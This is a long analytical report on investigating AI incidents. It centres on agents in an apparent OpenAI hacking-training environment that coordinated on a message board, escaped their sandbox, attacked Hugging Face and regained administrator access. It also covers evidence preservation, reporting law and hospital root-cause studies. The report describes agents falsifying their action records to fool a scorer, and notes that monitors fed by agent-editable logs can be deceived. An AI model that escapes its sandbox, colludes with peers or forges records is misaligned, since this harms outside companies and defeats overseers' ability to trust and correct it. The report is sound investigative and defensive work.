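An impossible task was also not enough by itself to make an agent use the main board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. If it had spread the tasks evenly over just 20,000 agents, about 4,400 would have had unsolved tasks, so most agents in that position never used the board.

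The transcripts still make a causal role more likely, because they show the order of events, which the ratio doesn't. METR traced the main board to an agent that had concluded, after hours of work, that the bug it was supposed to use couldn't produce the answer. The agent then posted a request for ideas. Something similar had happened in training on 8 May, when an agent couldn't open the Google Drive files it needed to complete a spreadsheet and then tried to break into Artifactory.

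OpenAI could settle much of the question in a sealed copy of the environment. It would repair a random half of the impossible tasks, randomly assign agents long or short limits on their runs, and count how often they tried to contact one another per hour of work. If the hourly rate was lower on the repaired tasks, impossibility itself contributed to the attempts. If the rate stayed the same, the impossible tasks had led to more attempts mainly by keeping agents running longer.

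### The remedy that each hypothesis suggests

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat | Repair or remove the tasks | It is hard to tell which tasks are impossible |
| Long runs gave agents time to find a way out | Limit how long agents can reason | The test no longer measures the most a model can do |
| Training had rewarded cheating and probing | Change the rewards and retrain | It is slow, and some shortcuts are desirable |
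| A shared service gave agents a route to the internet | Isolate the network | The tendency to look for a way out remains |

These hypotheses can all be true at once. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate, because an agent needed a reason to look for a way out, the time to find one, a tendency to use it, and a route out. Removing any of the four might have prevented the attack, so OpenAI didn't have to work out which mattered most before it acted. It had good reason to start with the network, since isolation is comparatively quick and protects outsiders whatever the agents are trying to do.

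The remedies differ more in what else they would prevent. Repairing ExploitGym might be practical, since METR found that the agents themselves built exploitable versions of many targets. But repairing it would not have prevented the trouble in May, which came from a spreadsheet and a missing protein file. OpenAI also concedes that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every problem has a proper solution. A developer that relied on repairing tasks would have to find each faulty one before an agent did. The action plan in OpenAI's report includes isolation and changes to training, but not task repairs or limits on effort.

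The agents' messages may also have been a cause. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Repairing the tasks would remove the first reason, and training agents to distrust unofficial messages might weaken the second.

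### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work. In both accounts, a motive is the goal that an agent's actions and written reasoning indicate.

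METR's case rests partly on the agents' ability to calculate the "flags" they had to submit to pass their tasks. A flag is a piece of data meant to prove that an agent has broken into its target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the intended method too, so they wanted to know how that check worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

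METR also had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The labelling agents tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They labelled the scorer as the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and it thinks the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another agent's records for the solution in them, or for clues about how the scorer had treated it.

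The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI describes agents tampering with their own output to fool the scorer, so OpenAI knew about that goal. METR found that agents spent the board's first hours working together on valid solutions, but by 10 July had mostly turned to deceiving the scorer. Many agents also had no clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote about looking through other agents' logs in case they contained something new.

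Investigators could test the accounts against the existing transcripts by finding agents that already knew their flag and believed their task was impossible, then checking what those agents opened first inside Hugging Face. A sealed experiment would be a cleaner test. Researchers would choose difficult but solvable tasks and give one group of agents a worked solution, another a full description of the scorer, and a third neither. If METR is right, the description should reduce the searching more than the solution does. OpenAI would have to restore the research model to run this experiment, or settle for an answer about GPT-5.6 Sol.

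Network isolation helps whatever the agents' motive was, because a sealed sandbox keeps them from both solutions and clues about the scorer. Monitoring and training depend more on the motive. A monitor built to notice agents downloading answers might miss one that is studying the scorer, and keeping answers off the internet wouldn't discourage an agent that already has them. Telling agents exactly how the scorer works might have prevented the attack if METR is right, but many would presumably have cheated anyway by submitting the flags they had calculated. OpenAI's training plan covers attempts to exploit rewards, graders and tools in general, which is sensible while the motive remains uncertain.

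### Whether "root cause" is the wrong idea

Leveson and other analysts object that searching for a single root cause oversimplifies accidents. For example, OpenAI set out to understand "the root cause" of the agents' behaviour, then attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. If the attack needed all three, removing any one would have prevented it, so each meets the usual definition of a root cause. A factor the attack didn't need doesn't meet the definition, even if it made the attack much more likely. In either case, the term doesn't help anyone decide which factor to remove.

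A team that gives up the term still has to make causal claims, however. Anyone who proposes a remedy is claiming that it will make similar incidents rarer or less harmful. A team that lists six contributing factors and acts on two has made that claim about those two. This is a claim about what would happen if something were different. The Howie guide keeps such claims out of the learning review, so somebody has to consider them when choosing remedies.

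Different remedies require different evidence. To justify isolating its sandboxes, OpenAI only had to establish that agents had got out through a shared service, which it knew within days of the July alert. To claim that new rewards will prevent another attack, it has to show that the old ones taught the model to behave as it did. So far, the evidence it has published for this consists of rising trends and some striking examples. OpenAI has good reason to stop rewarding cheating anyway, but it can't know how much of the problem that will remove without a retraining test.

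## Protecting the accuracy and confidentiality of incident evidence

To test why a model misbehaved, investigators need the model and its environment as they were at the time. A remedy usually changes one or the other, so even a correct fix can leave nobody able to explain the fault. Copying the system first avoids most of this problem. But investigators also need to be able to trust the copy and get permission to read it, and the law may require a report before they have finished.

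### How a remedy can destroy evidence

Retraining replaces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose the supplier of the retailer's chatbot retrains the model that lost track of conversations and discards the old weights. Customers stop complaining, but nobody can check whether the old model ignored earlier messages or never received them. If the retailer's software was dropping the messages, the next model may have the same problem.

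Other remedies erase other evidence. Patching a program normally means restarting it, which clears its working memory. Deleting an agent's files removes its notes to itself and to other agents. Rebuilding a server removes an intruder's changes and the traces of how the intruder made them. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists post-incident responses, data updates and retraining among the points in an AI system's life where things can go wrong.

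Engineers can often recreate an old version of ordinary software from its source code, but somebody has to keep a large model's weights. Repeating the training usually won't reproduce them, because chance differences between runs produce a slightly different model.

Evidence also disappears while people wait, so postponing the remedies isn't enough to protect it. METR found that most of its transcripts from the Hugging Face incident lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers (isolated compartments on a larger machine) sometimes reset and wiped their recent history. Logs also expire, suppliers withdraw old models, and people forget. A company can protect evidence by copying it early, whether it plans to finish the analysis or start on the remedies first.

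### What to preserve first

Investigators of computer break-ins usually start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, and the same rule suits AI systems. The table is roughly in that order.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How people lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Running state, such as working memory and open connections | What the system was doing when staff stopped it | Shutdown or an automatic reset |
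| Human decisions | Why people released, continued or restarted the system | Memories fade and chat messages expire |
| Prompts and other context | What the model had been told | Somebody edits the instructions or a source document |
| Configuration | Which permissions, network rules and monitors were active | The fix overwrites it |
| Tool records | What the system did | Logs expire, or an agent alters them |
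| Reasoning transcripts | What the agent seemed to be trying to do | The company never stored them, or deleted them for privacy |
| Model version and settings | Whether the behaviour happens again | The supplier withdraws the version, or retraining replaces it |
| Training data and rewards | Where the behaviour came from | Staff discard them after the training run |

A model's public name often doesn't identify the version. "GPT-4o" covered both the sycophantic update of April 2025 and the version OpenAI restored a few days later. The retailer should record the exact version its supplier was running each day and the settings that control how random the answers are. The retailer doesn't have the model's weights, so it depends on the supplier to keep them.

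Context is hard to preserve in full. Sidhu and colleagues warn that companies using AI systems may not be able to monitor everything a model receives, and that AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough for an investigator to trace what happened. When several agents exchange messages, each agent's context includes what the others wrote.

Companies often record human decisions less thoroughly than any other evidence about an incident. The organisational records that Sidhu and colleagues want to preserve, such as approval routes and assumptions about risk, don't show what people were thinking. An engineer who lets a test continue should write two or three sentences the same day about what she saw and why she wasn't worried. If she writes them a month later, after the test has caused an attack on another company, she will know the outcome and may honestly remember doubts she didn't have.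 OpenAI's account of 27 June would be more useful if it included a note like that.

If the training data is too large to copy, the company can keep the code that assigned the rewards, the intermediate versions of the model and a list of the datasets, and switch off any automatic deletion.

Whoever copies a file should also record its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changes the file, recalculating the hash will give a different code. The hash only helps if the company stores it where people who might change the file can't reach it. It can't show that the file was accurate when it was copied.

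How long to keep routine logs depends partly on a guess about how long an incident might go unnoticed. The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident. The Act's rule didn't cover the test involved, but a company that kept its logs for only six months could lose the evidence of a similar incident before discovering it.

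### Preserving evidence during a shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI had to preserve evidence while its agents were still active or might become active again. It kept the old Artifactory storage on 5 July and also had to deal with evidence outside its own systems.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service. Anyone could read the files, so leaving them in place was risky. OpenAI describes "a controlled process to preserve and remove" them. The files included the credentials that linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. If the responders had simply deleted the files, they might have taken longer to make the connection. They would probably still have made it, because Hugging Face had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

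The responders also deliberately destroyed some of the system's state. They erased and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding a whole cluster with its database and storage. In describing these steps, OpenAI doesn't mention whether anyone copied the machines first. Speed may have mattered more than making copies, because the agents had administrator rights.

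Evidence of an agent's break-in has to be moved somewhere other agents can't reach, because it may include working tools. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found code and material for a security key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

Evidence collected late may already have been altered. OpenAI collected the copy of the message board that METR studied on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran Artifactory. By then the agents could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much, because it saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. It can't rule this out, because it had no transcripts from the 19 July break-in. If OpenAI had been copying the board automatically to separate storage,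 METR could have checked whether messages had been changed.

A company that locks a model away, as OpenAI did with its research model, should decide at the same time who may unlock it, for which experiments and in what environment. Otherwise the company will have preserved the most important piece of evidence, but analysts won't be able to use it.

### When the record itself is false

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity records, and METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the cases it noticed were small tests and easy to spot. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some falsified entries that METR found in other ways.

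Successful falsification is harder to detect because a good forgery would look like an ordinary record. METR argues that forgery that left no trace would be a large step up from the small tests it saw, and that it would expect to have found some cases in between. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for the days after 13 July, when agents gained new powers and METR had no transcripts.

In the cases METR examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not misleading investigators. This makes little difference to an analyst, who has to read the same record either way.

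An agent's transcript is therefore best treated as one account of what happened and compared with records the agent couldn't write to, such as logs from the network, the tool it was using, and any outside company it contacted. For example, in METR's transcripts, agents appeared to lose access to Hugging Face on 13 July, and Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access on that date.

METR also tested whether its records were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in the period, but that it had only a little over 90% of what those agents did there. The missing records hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated, but they could easily include the moment when one particular agent first thought of something.

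The timing of individual actions was also uncertain, because the transcripts included only approximate start and end times for each run. METR estimated when the actions occurred and checked its estimates against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 of them. An analyst needs to know the order of events to determine which caused which, and here that order sometimes depends on estimated times.

The agents made little effort to change their written reasoning, and many plainly recorded there their plans to alter the record of their actions. The reasoning was therefore in one respect a better guide to this incident than the action record. Analysts shouldn't rely on this in future incidents, because METR isn't sure why the agents assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning.

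False records also affect the remedies. If OpenAI's expanded monitoring gets its list of actions from a record the agent can change, the agent may be able to deceive the monitor as it hoped to deceive the scorer. OpenAI could fix this before finishing its analysis by feeding the monitor from logs the agent can't change.

### Using an AI model to read the evidence

Many of METR's transcripts were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that read them often managed other agents. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had to rely on the agents' conclusions "to a substantial extent".

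METR doubts this work partly because the agents made mistakes that its staff were slow to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects it missed other errors.

It also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries may make the attackers' motives look better than they were and their teamwork more impressive, because the model often adopted an agent's viewpoint. The investigators couldn't always correct for this because they had no time to read the original transcript closely for many of the incidents they describe.

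The analysis agents may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR suggests that reading about agents cooperating in this way could make the model more inclined to do so itself. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident it would have detected them.

METR thinks a sensible human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample and know much less about the rest, so using GPT-5.6 Sol was probably right. Some findings depend on the model more than others. A reader can be fairly sure that the message board existed and that hundreds of agents used it, because the messages survive. METR's figures for the agents' motives are less certain, because they depend on labels that the model assigned.

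Future investigators could measure some of these problems by adding a few transcripts whose contents they already know and checking what the model reports about them. They could also have a model from another developer read part of the evidence, then investigate where the two models disagree. The two models may share a bias, so people should still read some transcripts from start to finish. They should choose these transcripts at random, because if the model selects what they read, they can find errors only in that selection.

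### Legal privilege and its costs

Investigators may be unable to share reliable evidence. OpenAI writes that outside experts, including CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel" (its lawyers). Companies often hire experts this way after a cyberattack. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects work done because a company expects to be sued. Both protections may extend to experts who work for the lawyers.

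Legal privilege protects what people tell lawyers or write for them, but not the underlying facts. OpenAI couldn't keep a server log out of a lawsuit just by sending it to a lawyer. An expert's explanation of why the safeguards failed is easier to protect, but engineers elsewhere would learn the most from it.

Courts look at why a company commissioned an investigation when deciding whether it can keep the results confidential. After the US retailer Target lost customers' payment data, it ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers. In 2015 a federal court let it withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. In 2020 a court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit.

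Those rulings give a company a reason unrelated to learning to separate analysis from remedies. To keep a report privileged, the company's lawyers may limit who reads it, and may exclude the engineers who have to prevent the next incident. The lawyers may also prefer that the experts write no recommendations, because a plaintiff could use a rejected recommendation to argue that the company knew about a risk and ignored it. Running two investigations, as Target did, gives the engineers a report they can read, but it costs more, and the ordinary report may be less detailed than the privileged one.

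### Trade secrets and personal data

When investigators redact trade secrets, readers can't check the affected claims for themselves. METR put curly brackets around the passages where it had to paraphrase the agents' reasoning, and it stated at the top of its report whether any important redactions were not indicated in the text. Other investigators could easily do both. Readers would then know where they were relying on somebody else's judgement, although they still couldn't see the redacted evidence.

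Keeping less personal data protects customers better but makes an incident harder to trace. The retailer's investigators need complete conversations to find out when the chatbot lost track, but those conversations are full of customers' personal details. Sidhu and colleagues point out that replacing names with codes doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes work out who the people are.

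A sensible compromise is to give most analysts a version of the evidence without names and let two or three people open the originals when necessary. The company should also set a date for deleting the originals. In the EU, customers can ask a company to erase their data, although the law exempts data the company needs for legal claims. A retailer that automatically fulfills every erasure request during an investigation could delete its own evidence.

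### Classified lessons and confidential witnesses

A military organisation can share sensitive evidence widely inside a closed network. NATO tracks its lessons on a secret network. JALLC publishes its analysis reports on that network and, where appropriate, on an unclassified portal. The public can read short factsheets.

Classification keeps an enemy from reading about a weakness, but it can also shut out people who could fix it. In the invented exercise, the engineers who wrote the model would probably have no access to the secret network. They might know that NATO had asked for more testing but not be able to read why. The headquarters could write an unclassified version for them if someone has the time and authority to decide what to leave out.

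The US armed forces treat some evidence differently depending on why it was collected. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force normally holds a safety investigation, whose only aim is to prevent another accident. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force doesn't use the witnesses' statements to discipline or sue anyone. A separate legal investigation produces a report for the public and the courts. Its investigators receive factual evidence from the safety investigation, such as recorder data, but not its confidential statements or conclusions, so they have to interview witnesses again. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements from a company that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

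This arrangement separates investigation for learning from investigation for blame, but it keeps analysis and remedies together, since the safety investigators both look for causes and recommend changes. Its drawbacks are that bereaved families may never learn what the safety board concluded, and that the two investigations can disagree.

US law has no general equivalent for AI developers. If an OpenAI engineer explained frankly in an interview why the June run continued, California could quote the explanation in its lawsuit unless a lawyer's involvement had made it privileged. Legislators could similarly protect such interviews while still letting courts examine the logs and the decisions themselves. Turri suggests a smaller step, a reporting channel that removes people's names, as aviation already has. It would work less well for a famous incident, because colleagues could guess who had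 been on call.

### What the law requires, and by when

Reporting laws give regulators an early warning, and for that purpose a partial account now is more useful than a complete one next year. A study by JALLC typically takes six to nine months. The rules below all give developers much less time than that to make a first report.

| Rule | First report due | Can it come before the analysis is complete? | Application |
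|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, the article allows an incomplete report | General date 2 August 2026, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice: the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, with updates at least every four weeks | The legal duty behind it has applied since August 2025 |
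| California's SB 53: frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes, and the developer may amend it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act: frontier models | 72 hours | In practice, since three days is too short for a full analysis | 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the most detailed sequence. It applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. The deadlines in the table are outer limits, counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. The national regulator has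 seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, so it may order a change before anyone has explained the incident.

Under the article, the investigation "shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". EU law therefore allows providers to choose a remedy before they finish the analysis. To protect the evidence, they must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

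Suppose software that ranks job applicants turns out to mark down people who have taken sick leave. The provider suspects one group of training examples and wants to retrain the live system without them to see whether the problem goes away. Under Article 73 it would have to tell the regulator first, but it wouldn't have to wait for permission. It could also run the experiment on a copy, which wouldn't affect the evidence.

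It is less clear whether the rule covers a change made purely as a fix. The text restricts an "investigation which involves altering" the system. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes the limit more broadly, as a ban on altering the system during the investigation without informing the authorities if the change could affect later analysis. A cautious provider would follow the broader reading, since notifying them takes little time and keeping a copy of the old system would address most objections.

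The starting date of Article 73 is also open to argument. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the Act's general application date, except for provisions with their own dates. The amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and a company could argue that it legally has no such system until the postponed rules take effect. Providers would be unwise to wait for a court to settle this before they start keeping evidence.

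The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty several aims, including early warning and holding providers accountable. These aims can conflict, because a company that expects to be held responsible will report only what it can prove and leave out suspicions that could warn others.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Among other things, signatories agree to supply a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause early on, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report.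 That report is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, and the developer must keep its records for at least five years.

Sixty days is short for some methods of establishing a cause. A retraining test on a large model could take longer, and in early October OpenAI expected to need months more to review its data. However, the 60 days start only once the incident is resolved, and that date can be disputed. A developer that meets the deadline with a plausible hypothesis should be free to correct it later, as Anthropic did in September.

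SB 53 requires much less explanation. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a root cause or a remedy. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law, which should make developers more willing to be frank but prevents outside researchers from getting the reports through records requests.

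Deciding whether an incident qualifies can take analysis. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers agents that falsified their records to fool a scorer during a hacking test. RAISE uses the same definition, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that is slow to decide can therefore delay its report to New York without missing the deadline.

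Early reports are useful only if readers can tell which parts are guesses. Sidhu and colleagues propose that developers mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that regulators give the first report a number that links it to later ones. OpenAI could have filed such a report in July, since it published a first notice the day after it connected its agents with Hugging Face, well within a 15-day limit.

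## Whether separating analysis from remedies produces better remedies

None of the studies below assigned similar incidents to separate and combined reviews and then compared the remedies. Most come from hospitals and examine what kinds of remedies investigators propose, how many of them managers carry out, and what changed when England's National Health Service (NHS) told investigators to stop writing recommendations. They suggest that better analysis doesn't reliably lead to stronger remedies, and that organisations lose many remedies between the investigators' report and the people who would have to act on it.

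### Why investigators don't always fix what they find

*What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2010) reports interviews with 22 accident investigators from several fields in Sweden about what makes it hard to find an accident's causes and choose remedies that remove them. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed biased thinking and politics. These investigators described a much wider range of obstacles, most of which had more to do with their organisations than with anyone's reasoning.

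Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes that somebody already had a practical way to remedy. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes the same habit in hospitals, where a team may end its analysis at a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes the hospital couldn't address. Both accounts support the worry, common among software engineers, that people look only for what they can fix. They give less support to a ban on discussing fixes, since an investigator can keep a remedy in mind without mentioning it.

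Professional investigators may have the opposite problem and give remedies too little attention. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2014) cites a study of 108 Swedish investigators, who spent surprisingly little time on recommendations compared with the rest of their work. A rule against discussing fixes during the analysis would protect the part of their work that already gets most of the attention.

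### Weak remedies from hospital investigations

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people behaving perfectly. The best remedies remove the hazard, the next best put a barrier in front of it, and the weakest warn people about it. RCA2, a 2015 guide from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, ranks remedies for hospitals in a similar way. Its stronger actions include physical changes and devices that make a mistake impossible, and its weaker ones include training and new policies.

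Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined all 302 root-cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out on reportable incidents between 2001 and 2008. Reviewers had proposed remedies in only 106 of them. The most common types were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). (The paper gives the total number of remedies as 731 in its abstract and 499 in its results. The lower figure fits its average of 4.7 per investigation.)

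In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers decided that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written", attributed the event to human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two staff meetings. Surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated every case.

At the hospital, a team of six to eight people met once or twice, interviewed those involved, and settled the causes and remedies in the same report. Kellogg and colleagues had no separated reviews to compare these with, so they cannot tell whether the combined format led to the weak remedies, as someone who favours separation might argue. They note that no trial had tested whether root-cause analysis works at all. Without a comparison, it is also possible that objects would have been left behind more often if nobody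 had investigated.

A case from Peerally and colleagues suggests that a good analysis can still be followed by ineffective remedies. A surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double-check had failed. The hospital's action plan included a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens.

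The investigators had found the second lens, so more time for analysis would probably have changed little. They needed someone who could design a way to keep the wrong lens out of the room. Peerally and colleagues blame weak remedies partly on local investigation teams' limited expertise in designing them. That limitation supports holding a second meeting with different people, and it is a better reason for separation than the claim that early suggestions spoil the analysis.

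### England's separation of learning from safety actions

The NHS in England has tried a similar separation. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), published in August 2022, replaced a system built on root-cause analysis. Under NHS England's *Safety action development guide* (2022), an investigation ends with "areas for improvement", which identify where change is needed but not how to achieve it. Staff then develop "safety actions" for each area and decide how to monitor them. The guide avoids the word "recommendations" to discourage "solutionising at an early stage". It also notes that the right action depends on constraints outside the investigation.

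Brent Chapman puts the same limit on his action items meeting. In the lens case, the area for improvement might be how lenses reach the operating room, and people who run operating rooms would decide what to change.

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*. They studied a large NHS mental health trust that serves about 1.4 million people. They compared seven root-cause reports, randomly chosen from the 28 completed in the year from January 2022, with all seven full investigations completed under PSIRF in the year from January 2024. They then sorted every proposed remedy by strength. The last column of the table adds an AI example for each level.

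| Strength of remedy | Root-cause reports | PSIRF reports | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or replaces the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) | Removing a shared service that agents used to reach the internet |
| Design control, which works without relying on people's behaviour | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) | A date check in the refund tool |
| Administrative control, such as training or a new procedure | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) | A rule on when staff must escalate an alert |

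The share of weak remedies rose slightly under PSIRF, which is discouraging for anyone who expected separation to produce stronger ones. But the PSIRF reports contained more than twice as many remedies, so the number in the two stronger categories also rose, from 10 to 15. A hospital that adds ten reminders to one good design change raises its share of weak remedies without making patients less safe, unless the reminders distract staff from the design change. With only seven reports in each group, chance could explain either difference.

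The comparison also can't isolate the effect of separation, because PSIRF changed several other things at once. Investigators used a different method, involved families more, and did fewer full investigations, which may have left more time for each. The incidents also differed, since all seven PSIRF investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the earlier group included a medication error and an act of aggression.

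It is unclear how strictly the trust separated analysis from remedies. Challinor and colleagues took the remedies from the investigation reports, which, on a strict reading of the guide, would contain only areas for improvement. They counted improvements as well as actions, and some entries, such as a wish that professionals would show "in-depth professional curiosity", read more like goals that had not yet been turned into actions. A study that followed each area for improvement to the action the trust finally took might have found stronger remedies, or no action at all.

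The quality of the investigations seemed to improve. On a scale from 0 to 2, the score for recommendations that were systems-focused, evidence-based and developed collaboratively rose from 1.0 to 1.86. But the scoring tool was designed for the new approach, so it favours reports written that way. If the improvement is real, this trust got better analyses but roughly the same mix of remedies.

Other assessments of PSIRF found similar difficulties. The charity Patient Safety Learning concluded from early response plans that NHS organisations needed to do more to act on what they learn. In October 2025, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) reported in *Investigating under the patient safety incident response framework* that investigations often covered only one part of a patient's journey and missed chances for improvement elsewhere. According to HSSIB's *Mental health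 inpatient settings*, NHS England planned to revise the guidance behind PSIRF by summer 2026, so trusts may already be working differently.

NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (PSIRF) also lets a trust skip investigating another incident of a familiar type if it is already working on the known contributing factors and monitoring whether its actions work. An AI developer could adopt the same rule. When an agent gets out of a sandbox by a route that engineers are already closing, the engineers may do more good by finishing that work than by holding another review. The developer would have to be confident that the route was the same, since OpenAI's second escape in July 2026 used a different one.

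### Why research on debriefs doesn't settle the question

HSSIB also found that many English hospitals now hold an after-action review after incidents that would once have led to an investigation. The evidence for such reviews is much stronger than for formal investigations. Meta-analyses by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) and Keiser and Arthur (2021) found that people who debrief generally perform better afterwards than people who don't.

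These results provide little evidence about separation because the main comparison is between debriefing and not debriefing. In a typical debrief, participants discuss both what happened and what they will do differently next time, so the debriefed group gets both analysis and remedies while the comparison group gets neither. To measure the effect of separation, researchers would need to debrief both groups and let only one of them discuss changes while it was still working out what happened.

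The remedies also differ from those in a software review. A flight crew that handles a simulated engine failure badly can talk it over and apply its own remedy on the next attempt, without having to win a budget, write code or persuade another department. Debriefs therefore avoid the handover from analysis to action, where organisations lose many of their remedies.

### Remedies lost in the handover

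Wrigstad and colleagues tracked the recommendations from 55 investigations involving anaesthesia or intensive care at a Swedish university hospital between 2008 and 2010. A senior manager commissioned each investigation, a small team carried it out and wrote recommendations, and the manager was responsible for acting on them. In 2012 the researchers asked the managers, or their successors, what had happened to 254 recommendations. The hospital had acted on 45% of them and had not acted on 33%. The respondents could not say whether it had acted on the other 22%.

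The hospital kept no proper record of what it had done, so these figures depend on people's memories, but they are in line with other estimates. Peerally and colleagues estimate that hospitals carry out between 45% and 70% of remedies after root-cause analyses.

Staff turnover seems to be a major reason the hospital didn't act on more of the recommendations. The hospital had replaced the chief medical officer responsible for 29 of the investigations, and the successor had dealt with only three of them. Newly appointed heads of department had dealt with six out of 41 investigations. More thorough investigations didn't clearly lead to more action. The hospital acted on 45% of recommendations from investigations that took up to 40 working hours, 37% from those of medium length, and 52% from those that took more than 80 hours.

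Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that remedies succeed when they are "close in time" and "close in space", meaning within the department that asked for the investigation. The evidence for closeness in space is weaker than it looks, because although 73% of the completed remedies were local, most of the recommendations were too. The hospital acted on 47% of the local recommendations and 42% of those that needed cooperation from elsewhere in the hospital, a small difference. Only seven recommendations needed help from outside the hospital, and it acted on one.

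In 19 of 50 cases, staff had also made changes that weren't in the report. One manager said that after the formal exercise, senior colleagues had drawn "a pragmatic conclusion" of their own. Another said that investigations often come to strange results when the people who do the work take no part in the change. These managers may have rejected good advice, or the investigators may have misunderstood the department. We can't tell which from the study, because it didn't measure whether any of the changes worked.

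These concerns apply mainly when different people handle the analysis and the remedies. They apply much less when the same people hold two meetings, as Etsy and Microsoft suggest, because participants in the second meeting will remember the first. The concerns are greater for an AI developer that brings in outside investigators, especially if their report arrives after the engineers who ran the failed test have moved to another team.

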